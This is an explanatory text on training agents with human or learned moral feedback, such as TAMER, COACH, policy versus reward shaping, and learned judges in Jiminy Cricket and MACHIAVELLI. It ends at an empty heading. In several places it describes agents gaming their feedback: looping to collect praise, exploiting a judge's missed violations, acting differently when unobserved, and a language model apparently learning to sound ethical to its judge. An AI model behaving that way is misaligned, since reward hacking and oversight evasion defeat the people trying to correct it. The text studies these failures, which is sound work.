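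Mild praise can discourage a move more than silence does. Suppose enthusiastic praise has taught the robot to predict feedback of 4 for the detour, and it predicts 2 for another move that the person once liked. If the person now rates the detour a mild 1 twice, a learning rate of one half lowers the prediction for the detour from 4 to 1.75, and the robot switches to the other move.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after a single reward for staying. That reward was weaker than the earlier ones, so it lowered the robot's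 estimate of the reward for staying.

TAMER also leaves out the task reward. This gives the person full control, but the person then has to teach the robot the whole way to the goal. Once the robot turns away from the protected cell, it has no reason to continue towards the goal unless somebody has praised that too. In earlier tests on Tetris and a simulated car, TAMER agents learned good behaviour quickly, but many agents trained on the task reward later outperformed them.

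### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret approval as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the person thinks that crossing the protected cell does 3 points of harm, so that the shortcut is worth 16 in total and the detour 17. If the robot crosses nine times out of ten, its usual behaviour is worth 16.1 and the detour has an advantage of 0.9. Once the robot takes the detour 99 times out of 100, its usual behaviour is worth 16.99 and the advantage is 0.01. A person who praises in proportion to the advantage will therefore gradually stop praising the detour as it becomes a habit.

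Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans or COACH, changes the policy directly. If $\beta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy and $f$ for the person's feedback, the rule is

$$\Delta\beta = \alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_{\beta}\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing the update by the action's probability compensates for the agent taking common actions more often. For example, a robot might keep one preference number for each route and turn these numbers into probabilities with the Boltzmann distribution at a temperature of 1. With a learning rate of 1, a single "good" of 0.9 then raises the probability of the detour from 0.10 to 0.36.

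When $f$ is zero the policy does not change, so if the person says nothing, the robot keeps taking the detour. If it later slips and crosses the cell, the advantage of that act is −0.99, and the person's objection moves the policy back toward the detour. Faint praise can't make the robot unlearn the detour either, because any positive $f$ makes the action more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved according to its label for two rounds. In the third round every dog behaved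 like an alright dog, and the researchers compared the feedback, from −50 to 50, that people gave its first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly before and to scold the same step otherwise. This is a problem for any method that assumes people always judge an action the same way. If a robot used to cross two protected cells and now crosses only one, a person may call the new route "good" this week and "bad" next week, once the robot knows a route that crosses none. TAMER's estimate for that route would follow the latest comments, while a method that subtracts "wrong" labels from "right" ones could end up at zero.

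The results don't fit the advantage formula exactly, however. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people scolded the alright dog for doing what it had already done twice. They seem to have compared its behaviour both with what it had done before and with what they wanted it to do.

COACH taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER taught it only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did all the training, using the kind of feedback COACH was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show how COACH would do with an ordinary user. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can perform sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant that updates by episode and proved that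 it converges for all three.

### Approval as a label

Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping, from 2013, reads "good" as evidence that the action is the right one. Wu and Lin borrowed its formula to estimate their human policy. With two routes and an assumed probability $C$ that each label is correct, $n$ "right" labels on the detour give odds of $(C/(1-C))^n$ to 1 that it is the best action. The robot also has a policy of its own, based on the task reward. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the odds:

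$$\frac{\pi(\text{detour})}{\pi(\text{shortcut})} = e^{(17-19)/\theta}\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{n}$$

With a temperature of 1 and $C = 0.95$, the robot takes the detour with probability 0.12 before any feedback, 0.72 after one "good" and 0.98 after two. When the person stops commenting, $n$ stays the same and so does the robot's behaviour.

Silence can also carry information. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a related method, SABL, which also estimates how often a person gives explicit praise or criticism. If a person usually speaks up only about mistakes, an agent can use this estimate to count silence as approval.

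### The same consequence counted twice

Adding approval to the task reward causes problems even if the person never stops commenting. Suppose the person judges the first step of each route all things considered, rating the shortcut 16 and the detour 17. The table shows the totals if the designer adds these ratings to the task reward, and if the designer adds only the penalty of 3 for the harm.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
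|---|---|---|
| Return from the task reward | 19 | 17 |
| Person's overall judgement | 16 | 17 |
| Task return plus overall judgement | 35 | 34 |
| Task return plus penalty for the harm | 16 | 17 |

Adding the person's overall judgement to the task reward makes the robot cross the protected cell, against that person's wishes. The detour's two extra steps count once in the task reward and again in the person's judgement, so they subtract 4 points, while the harm counts once and subtracts 3. The designer could avoid this by asking people to judge only the ethics of a step and ignore the route's length, but people may find it hard to separate the two.

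Harm can also count more than once. Suppose the robot walks three squares to reach the protected cell, and the person, seeing where it is heading, says "bad" at each step and again when it enters the cell. If each "bad" counts as −3, one crossing adds −12 to the reward. The robot will then accept a detour of up to 12 extra steps to avoid the harm, although the person thinks avoiding it is worth only three.

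TAMER avoids both mistakes because it compares verdicts only on actions available in the same square. COACH also avoids them when the feedback is an advantage, since it uses each comment to adjust one choice and doesn't pass it back as a reward to earlier choices.

### People use praise to inform

Whether summing is a mistake in practice depends on what people mean when they praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments, published in 2019 as *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to a house in the top right. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top to avoid the four garden squares. Participants could respond to each move with anything from a mild shock, through scolding, silence and praise, to a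 few treats, and the researchers coded these responses from −1 to 1.

The task separates two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner adds up the feedback, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A signalling learner infers which policy $\pi^*$ the teacher has in mind from the feedback $f_i$ on each action so far:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

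The signalling learner then follows the inferred policy. If a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, this learner works out the route. The reward-maximising learner can instead walk most of the way to the house, cut back through the garden to the start and begin again, collecting four praises and two scoldings on each loop. It can repeat the loop indefinitely.

In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on single moves by 24 different dogs. The loop earned an average of 1.20 in feedback. Most people knew that a dog would enjoy the loop, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. By their own opinions of what a dog would like, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating.

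The participants used two main strategies. Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could keep earning praise by pacing back and forth. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

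The kind of feedback made no detectable difference to how many people created a loop. In a repeat with 80 people, half used only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and half used only words. Of the 40 people in each group, 36 created a loop with physical feedback and 35 with words. So people used physical feedback as messages too.

Two more experiments examined how people's feedback changes as a dog improves. In the first, 37 people trained one dog whose progress the researchers had programmed in advance. They praised correct steps less as the dog got better, but they didn't stop, and on the last day the loop still earned 0.67. In the second, 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. By then the total for the loop was no longer significantly different from zero, though people still praised the correct steps. The test case, in which the person goes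 completely silent, therefore simplifies a real tendency to praise less over time.

In the last three experiments, with 180 people in each, the learners actually responded to feedback. Each person trained one of six kinds of learner for ten simulated days. Four kinds maximised reward, and two treated the feedback as signals. People taught all six kinds to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as signals went into the house consistently. The reward-maximising learners usually kept collecting praise along the way.

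The participants didn't correct the problem. They didn't reduce their praise more for learners that exploited it, and in one experiment they praised the learners that were best at exploiting it slightly more. The result held when the dog never made random moves, and again when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Simulated teachers could teach all six learners by praising only arrival and punishing steps into the garden or backwards, but people didn't naturally give the feedback that a reward-maximising learner needs.

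Ho and colleagues also cite studies of revenge, in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they had understood the message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. In their study, people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

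These findings are strong evidence against summing ordinary praise, though they come from one small grid designed to allow loops. When a learner faces a single choice, the two readings recommend the same action. The participants taught virtual dogs and children, and they may treat a machine differently if they know it adds up points. The experiments also had no task reward. For the robot, a task reward of −1 per step would make the total reward for some loops negative, but only if the praise is small compared with it.

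### A price or a block

Once the agent has a model of what a person approves of, the designer has to decide where in the learning process to use it. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of combining TAMER's predictions with a task reward. These included adding the predictions to the reward, adding them to the Q-values, using them only when choosing an action, and turning them into a potential. On Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to climb a hill, several of these methods did better than the predictions or the task reward alone.

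Knox and Stone treat the task reward as flawless by definition and human feedback as informative but flawed. They therefore wanted the human influence to fade, as it does in Behboudian and colleagues' explicit shaping. In some versions they cut its weight by 2 per cent after every episode. In ethics shaping the human influence needs to last, but the designer, like Knox and Stone, must choose between changing the reward and changing how the agent picks an action.

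Reward shaping passes an ethical penalty back to earlier choices. If a corridor of five squares leads only to the protected cell, a penalty on the cell lowers the value of the last square in the corridor, then of the square before it, and so on back to the entrance. The robot therefore learns not to enter the corridor.

The strictest form of policy shaping removes the forbidden action from the robot's choices. If the robot's Q-values come from the task reward alone, entering the corridor still has the highest value, so the robot walks to the end, can't enter the cell, and has to come back. The same problem can occur at the original start square. The detour is worth 17 there, and so is stepping away in another direction, because the Q-values are calculated as if the robot could come back and enter the cell. The robot may therefore repeatedly step away, return and meet the block.

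A designer can fix this by computing each Q-value from permitted actions only. Stepping away and coming back to take the detour is then worth 15, so the robot sets off on the detour at once. However, the Q-values then account only for the lost time, so they give the robot no moral reason to avoid situations where every option is bad. In Wu and Lin's driving task, for example, a car sometimes has to hit either another car or a cat. Blocking actions can't help at that point because no acceptable action is left, but a penalty can teach the car to change lanes earlier.

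Unlike a finite penalty, a strict block keeps the robot out of the cell however large the task reward for crossing. The formula that multiplies odds doesn't impose a strict block, because each "good" label offsets a task-reward lead of only $\theta \ln 19$, or about 2.94 points at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, it takes 340 labels to outweigh a lead of 1,000 points. Labels used this way therefore act as a finite penalty, which the designer sets indirectly through $C$ and the temperature.

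A strict block has no exceptions, so it keeps out even a robot carrying urgent medicine when the detour is closed. It also makes a wrong objection to a harmless square harder to correct, because the robot never enters the square again and the person has no occasion to withdraw the objection. A robot trained with a penalty still enters the square when it explores, so a later "good" can correct the mistake. The block must also keep running after training ends, while a robot trained with a penalty has learned the detour and needs no further check unless the task changes.

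The two methods can work together. The robot learns from a penalty to plan around the protected cell, and a block stops it from entering when the penalty is too small.

### A judge who gives reasons

Even if the robot reads "good" correctly, it doesn't learn why the person approved. The person may object to crossing the protected cell because the floor is wet, because somebody is asleep next to it, or because the owner has forbidden it. A robot that has learned only that this cell is bad won't know what to do at the next one.

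In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) proposes feedback that teaches an agent reasons. In her example, an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge where people stand and sometimes fall into the water. The agent must avoid pushing anyone off, and it must interrupt its delivery to rescue people who would otherwise drown.

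The agent keeps a set of default rules, each of which links a fact to an obligation and can give way to other rules. One rule links a person in the water to the duty to rescue them, and another links a person on the bridge to the duty not to push them in. If the agent ignores someone who is drowning, a moral judge (for instance, a group of people with a stake in the system) tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the missing rule. The judge can also teach it which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both. Dargasz bases the logic on the philosopher John Horty's account of how reasons support and defeat one another.

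Unlike a number attached to one state, a rule about people in water applies to any river with people in it. But the agent can only learn rules about facts it can recognise, and the quality of the rules depends on the judge. Dargasz suggests that an agent which has learned to put rescue first, and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, and a judge who did would teach the agent the opposite priority.

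Her design combines the two methods compared above. She suggests enforcing a prohibition, such as not pushing people, with a shield that blocks the action, and teaching a duty to act, such as rescue, with reinforcement learning. In the prototype the judge is a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that an agent can acquire reasons from consistent feedback, but not how well it would learn from real people.

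The last step also uses rewards, because the agent has to learn how to carry out a rescue. Dargasz lists finding the right reward function for turning obligations into behaviour as a problem for future work. Like other repeatable bonuses, a bonus for every rescue could be exploited. The agent could get more reward by knocking people into the water and pulling them out again, unless something blocked it from pushing them.

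## Sparse signals and learned judges

The judge in Dargasz's prototype is a program, so it can keep giving feedback indefinitely. Human judges get bored and leave, so an agent receives far fewer human comments than it takes actions. Comments can be missing because nobody has been in the agent's situation, because people comment on only some of the acts they object to, or because they stop commenting while the agent is still learning. These gaps have different effects on what the agent learns.

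### Gaps in the signal

Under Wu and Lin's method, a square that no human has visited gives no shaping reward, so the robot acts there on the task reward alone. Penalties elsewhere can also push the robot toward such squares. Suppose a second protected cell lies on another route to the goal, which takes three steps and returns 18, and no human records cover that part of the floor. A penalty of 3 on the first cell lowers the shortcut's return from 19 to 16. The detour returns 17, so the route through the second cell is now the best, and the robot crosses that protected cell instead of the first.

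Where people do watch, they may object only now and then. Suppose a person objects to a crossing with probability $q$, and each objection subtracts $p$ from the reward. A crossing then costs $qp$ on average and the shortcut is worth $19 - qp$, so the detour is better when

$$p > \frac{2}{q}$$

If the person objects to every crossing, any penalty above 2 is enough. If they object to one crossing in ten, the penalty must exceed 20, and if they object to one in a hundred, it must exceed 200.

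The designer has to guess $q$. A penalty of 21 works if the person objects to one crossing in ten. If they object to only one in twenty, the average penalty per crossing is 1.05 and the robot crosses. If a more attentive colleague takes over and objects every time, the robot will walk up to 20 extra steps to avoid a single crossing.

Rare, large penalties also make learning erratic, because the robot learns from single trips rather than averages. With a penalty of 25, $q = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the robot's estimate for the shortcut averages 16.5 in the long run. One objection lowers it from that average to 14.25. The chance that nobody objects on the next nine crossings is 39 per cent. If nobody does, the estimate rises back above 17, and the robot prefers the shortcut again until somebody objects. A smaller learning rate reduces these relapses but slows all learning.

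The formula assumes that the robot can't predict when the person will object. If its state records whether anyone else is in the room, $q$ is high in some states and zero in others. The robot then learns to take the detour when someone is there and the shortcut when it is alone. Increasing the penalty doesn't change what it does alone.

An agent can avoid the factor $1/q$ by learning only from the comments, as TAMER does. If every objection is worth −3, the average comment on a crossing is −3 however rarely people comment. A model trained on those comments can apply the −3 to every crossing, including the ones nobody saw, so the penalty only has to exceed 2.

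When feedback ends while learning continues, the penalty disappears from the reward but stays in the Q-values for a while. Suppose a person has penalized every crossing by 3, so that the shortcut's estimate is 16, and then leaves. At first the robot keeps taking the detour, because it updates the shortcut's estimate only when it crosses, and it now crosses only when exploring. If it picks a random direction at the start square on one trip in ten, it enters the protected cell on one trip in forty. With a learning rate of 0.1, four crossings without a penalty raise the estimate above 17, so after about 160 trips the robot returns to the shortcut permanently.

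A penalty of 30 would last for 26 crossings without feedback, or about 1,040 trips. After the person leaves, the old penalties only act as low starting values for a new learning problem, much like the potentials that Wiewiora analysed. If exploration stops at the same time as the feedback, the robot stays on the detour indefinitely. The effect of praise fades much faster, because the robot keeps taking the praised route.

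### Silence as feedback

In these examples, a lack of feedback is scored as zero or ignored. But in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues found that some trainers withhold feedback to show that an action is correct, or that it is incorrect, and that interpreting this accurately can significantly speed up learning. Their algorithms treat feedback as depending on both the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's strategy. A longer paper, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), criticised existing algorithms for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way.

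By Bayes' rule, the meaning of a trainer's silence depends heavily on the trainer's strategy. A trainer who objects to 80 per cent of wrong acts and praises 10 per cent of right ones is silent after 20 per cent of wrong acts and 90 per cent of right ones, so silence favours "right" by 4.5 to 1. If the trainer instead praises 80 per cent of right acts and objects to 10 per cent of wrong ones, silence favours "wrong" by the same ratio.

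The same reasoning helps with the person who objects to only one crossing in ten. Suppose this person never praises and mistakenly objects to one harmless act in a hundred. An objection favours "wrong" by 10 to 1, while each silent crossing favours "right" by only 1.1 to 1. About 24 silent crossings would cancel one objection, but a wrong act draws an objection about every ten crossings, so the evidence against crossing builds up without a penalty of 20. This evidence shows that crossing is wrong but not how wrong it is.

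This method fails badly if the person has left the room. A robot that assumes it has the first trainer, who objects to most wrong acts, will treat the silence of an empty room as approval. After three unobserved crossings, it puts the odds that crossing is right at 91 to 1. Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they collect signals passively from users. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that standard methods for such data do not apply, because the absence of feedback does not have to mean a negative opinion and some responses draw feedback more readily than others.

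### A judge trained on a comic strip

The main remedy for all these gaps is a learned judge, a model that people train once on a fixed set of moral judgements and then use to score every action the agent takes. It is always available, and if it generalises well, it also covers situations nobody has judged.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of a learned judge in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. The judge was a text classifier trained on the children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*, with Goofus's behaviour as the bad examples and Gallant's as the good ones. Its developers had reported up to 90 per cent accuracy on the comic, and 83 and 85 per cent on two other text collections it had not been trained on. It gives each description of an action two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for behaviour that follows social norms and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$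 for behaviour that breaks them.

The team built three small text games. In Playground World, a child getting ready for a match can help or annoy teammates. In Superhero World, the hero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, in fewer steps, by beating an informant and shooting the robbers. In Clerk World, a post office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and misses some of that reward each time they help somebody. The researchers asked 50 online workers to describe the actions in their own words, and the judge scored these descriptions.

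They compared an agent trained on the task reward with three that also used the judge. Two of these changed the reward, by multiplying it by $L_{\text{norm}}$ or by the difference between the two scores:

$$R' = R \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

The third used policy shaping. It learned from the task reward and multiplied its preference for each action by the same difference before choosing.

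In Playground World every agent reached the maximum task reward, and the policy-shaping agent and one of the reward-shaping agents took helpful or polite actions about 40 per cent of the time. In Superhero World the baseline favoured the violent route. The two reward-shaping agents almost always took the peaceful route and still finished the task, while the policy-shaping agent took it more often than not. In Clerk World the reward-shaping agents hardly ever helped anyone. The policy-shaping agent helped much more often but reached only about 40 per cent of the best task score. Al Nahian and colleagues concluded that policy shaping works better when good behaviour reduces task reward.

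Another possible reason is that their formula multiplies the task reward by the judge's score. The score therefore has no effect on an action whose task reward is zero, such as helping a customer. In Superhero World both routes lead to task rewards, which the score can make larger or smaller. Multiplying can also reverse the effect of the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives the robot −2 for entering the protected cell and +2 for every other move. Entering the cell has a task reward of −1, so it now earns +2, while each step on the detour earns −2. The shortcut returns 42 and the detour 34, so the shortcut's lead has grown from 2 to 8. The task rewards that Al Nahian and colleagues describe are all positive, so this didn't happen in their games, but it would in any task with a negative reward for each step. Adding the score to the task reward, as in the rest of ethics shaping, avoids both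 problems.

The judge also made odd mistakes. On average across the workers' descriptions, it rated "shoot robbers" as more likely to follow norms than to break them (0.324 against 0.289) and "go south" as more likely to break them (0.365 against 0.279). The wording of the descriptions affected the behavior of one of the reward-shaping agents, which the team tested with three different sets in Superhero World. The agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets, but mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third, where the judge had some labels backwards.

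### Jiminy Cricket

Later in 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tried a learned judge in much larger worlds in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They took 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s and spent six months marking the morally important events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. They labelled each event as good or bad, and recorded whom it affects and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3 (murder is a 3 and theft a 2). In the expert solutions, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

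The researchers used these marks for evaluation only, because they wanted to know whether moral knowledge from elsewhere would carry over. Their judge was RoBERTa-large, a language model, trained on the everyday moral cases in the ETHICS dataset. The program turned each command into a sentence beginning with "I" and passed it to the judge. If the judge's immorality score $f$ exceeded a threshold $\tau$, the program lowered that action's value when the agent chose:

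$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A deduction of 10 was large enough to act as a ban. For comparison, they tried reward shaping, with a reward of −0.5 for each action the judge flagged. They also ran both methods with an oracle that used the true marks instead of the judge.

The underlying agent, CALM, uses a language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. The agents started from five different positions in each game. "Immorality" in the table is the total severity of the harm to others in an episode, and the last column is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned.

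| Agent | Immorality | Points earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| CALM, reward shaping, learned judge | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| CALM, policy shaping, learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| CALM, reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| CALM, policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

Policy shaping with the learned judge cut immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its tables. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and about half of the total fall came from two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. The agent also committed fewer immoral acts than the baseline throughout training, including while it was exploring.

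Hendrycks and colleagues found reward shaping less effective than policy shaping, with both the judge and the oracle. But the two methods also differed in strength. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small to move the robot off the shortcut, while subtracting 10 from the Q-value would be more than enough. A reward penalty above the minimum ethical weight for each game might have closed much of the gap, but the paper doesn't report one. So neither of the 2021 experiments was a fair test of a well-designed ethical reward.

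The quality of the judge mattered more than the choice of method. The learned judge scored 63.4 per cent on a hard set of ETHICS questions. Replacing it with the oracle lowered immorality from 1.90 to 0.13 under policy shaping, so nearly all the remaining immoral acts came from the judge's mistakes. Using the judge's raw probability instead of a threshold was worse on both measures, with an immorality score of 2.42 and 3.08 per cent of the points, because small errors added noise to every choice.

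The claim that moral behavior does not lower an agent's score also applies only to agents that made little progress. They earned under 4 per cent of the points, and a ban on theft rarely matters that early in a game. The human expert took few unnecessary immoral actions but still had an immorality score of 14.12, so finishing these games seems to require some immoral actions.

### Steering agents in MACHIAVELLI

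The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, published in 2023, contains 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its labels cover more than 572,000 scenarios and record three kinds of bad conduct: ethical violations (such as deception, stealing and killing), gains in power, and harm to other characters' well-being. Its designers also built an agent with an "artificial conscience" that works like the Jiminy Cricket method. During training, a classifier scores each action, and the program subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful ones.

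Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, wanted to avoid retraining. They trained an agent for each of ten games on points alone, and a separate classifier for each kind of misconduct on other games in the benchmark. Then they applied policy shaping after training, by averaging the agent's choice probabilities with those from a classifier:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

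$\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the classifier decides alone. The table compares the agents. It gives points as a percentage of those available, and misconduct as a percentage of what an agent choosing at random commits.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
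| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Shaping after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Shaping after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Oracle using the true labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as better aligned than earlier ones, and it does produce fewer violations. But an agent with the conscience kept 93 per cent of the points at almost the same level of violations, while one shaped after training with $\alpha = 0.5$ lost nearly half of the points. At that setting, the shaped agent committed as many violations as one choosing at random and earned only slightly more points.

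The averaging formula probably explains much of this loss. At the robot's start square, if the temperature is 1, the trained policy enters the protected cell with probability 0.711 and takes each harmless direction with probability 0.096. A perfect classifier gives the protected cell no probability and each harmless direction a third, since it has no information about which one leads to the goal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot enters the cell with probability 0.36 and takes each harmless direction with probability 0.21. Entering the protected cell is still its most likely move, and when it avoids the cell, it starts the detour only a third of the time. Subtracting a penalty from the Q-values, as the conscience does, would rule out the cell and keep the task's ranking of the other moves.

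Shaping after training still has practical advantages. The agent doesn't need retraining when ethical priorities change, and a designer can target one kind of misconduct at a time. Reducing one kind often reduced others, as with killing and physical harm. But killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, which Mujtaba and colleagues attribute to games that offer a lie as the alternative to a murder. They also applied the method in reverse to agents trained with a conscience, which raised deception and killing close to the level of agents trained without one.

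Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight on an ethical penalty at each step. In their system, also tested on MACHIAVELLI, the weight rises after a violation and falls after an acceptable step, until violations settle at a rate the user has chosen. The system can respond only to violations that are detected. If only one in ten is detected, a target of 5 per cent for detected violations allows an actual rate of 50 per cent.

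### Harm that comes later

A judge that reads one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Suppose the detour goes through a gate that the robot should close behind it, and closing it takes one step. If the robot leaves the gate open, a dog gets out two steps later. "I walk on" is a harmless sentence, and nothing in it would lead a judge trained on short descriptions to flag it.

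Policy shaping can't correct this, because the dog's escape isn't an action the robot could refuse to take. Reward shaping can if the judge scores outcomes as well as actions. With a penalty of 3 when the dog escapes, leaving the gate open reduces the total reward more than taking one step to close it. Hendrycks and colleagues called this the fundamental advantage of reward shaping, but their learned judge received only the text of the command, so it couldn't score outcomes. For the penalty to work, the state must also record that the gate is open, and the dog must escape before the run ends, because otherwise the robot never receives the penalty.

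Doing nothing raises the same problem. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small environments modelled on the trolley problem, in which an agent heads for a goal while a trolley rolls towards people. In one of them, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. A judge given the text "I stay where I am" would not flag the choice that kills five. MoralityGym therefore scores outcomes as well as acts over whole runs, and ranks the norms against one another. Here, a norm against causing personal harm might outrank the norm against deaths in general.

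Scoring whole runs has its own drawback. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how developers train language models by reinforcement learning, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that a reward given only at the end of a long output is sparse and gives a weak learning signal. An agent that gets a bad score after a hundred steps can't tell from the score which step to change. Developers can score each step instead, but then the judge has to recognise early steps that will lead to harm. The designer of an ethical judge faces the same choice, and may need both kinds of score.

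### An agent can find the judge's errors

A judge that is right nine times out of ten can still be a poor guide for training, because the agent doesn't encounter its mistakes at random. The agent looks for the actions with the highest total reward, which can include profitable wrongs that the judge fails to flag. The classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues detected 89.6 per cent of violations on average. Suppose a robot has ten different forbidden shortcuts and the judge misses each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 65 per cent, and a single missed shortcut is enough for the robot to exploit.

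False alarms are also a problem because violations are rare. For killing and for trespassing, Mujtaba and colleagues had nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with their average accuracy of 88.8 per cent would catch about 90 of the real cases and wrongly flag about 2,200 harmless ones, or about 25 false alarms for each correct one. Raising the ethical weight to prevent real violations would also push the agent away from these harmless actions.

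Errors also grow when the agent reaches situations unlike those the judge was trained on. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports on a judge that compares choices in MACHIAVELLI. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, fell by 0.067 on games absent from its training data. The paper attributes the judge's limited accuracy to the human annotations and to a bias towards options in certain positions. Training an agent tends to produce behaviour that no annotator has labelled, so a drop measured on new games may understate the drop during training.

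An agent that writes its own text can also learn to produce text that the judge scores highly. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained language models to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Their reward was the game's payoff plus half of a score that another language model, the judge, gave to their moral reasoning. For the smallest model (2 billion parameters), the judge's scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Singh concludes that this model learned to say ethical things rather than do them. When prompts pushed it towards unethical choices, it resisted less well than a model rewarded for its actions. For the largest model (27 billion parameters), the scores varied more and the two kinds of training performed about equally well.

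This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model exploited its judge. The judge may instead have failed to tell good reasoning from bad, since its scores were almost the same for every answer and a constant score can't favour one action over another. Singh also lists forms of exploitation that the experiments couldn't rule out, such as writing longer answers, hedging, naming ethical theories, and drifting towards the judge's moral opinions. Nobody had checked this judge against human moral judgements.

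That last gap is common in newer work. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model on ambiguous moral scenarios and found that it applied utilitarian and duty-based reasoning more consistently to scenarios it had not trained on. This shows that moral judgements can generalise from a fixed set. People had filtered and labelled the original scenarios, but a language model had selected the action that each ethical theory recommends. AMULED, which replaces human feedback with language models during training, also depends on machine judgements.

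A designer can limit the damage by asking people about what the trained agent does and then retraining the judge on their answers. This takes fewer questions than it might seem, because a trained agent does only a few things often. For the robot, a person would check only the squares on the route it has settled on. If the judge was wrong about one of those squares, the corrected penalty will send the robot to its next-best route, and someone has to check that route too.

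## Biased signals

Random errors in human feedback average out as people supply more of it, but bias does not. Suppose people watch the robot cross the protected cell and rate the harm, whose true value is 3. If their ratings scatter evenly around 3 with a standard deviation of 3, the average of 100 ratings will almost always fall between 2 and 4, and a penalty of that size makes the robot take the detour. If everyone instead underrates the harm by 1.5, the average settles near 1.5 however many people give ratings. That is below the minimum ethical weight of 2, so the robot crosses.

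### Rare acts and wrong acts

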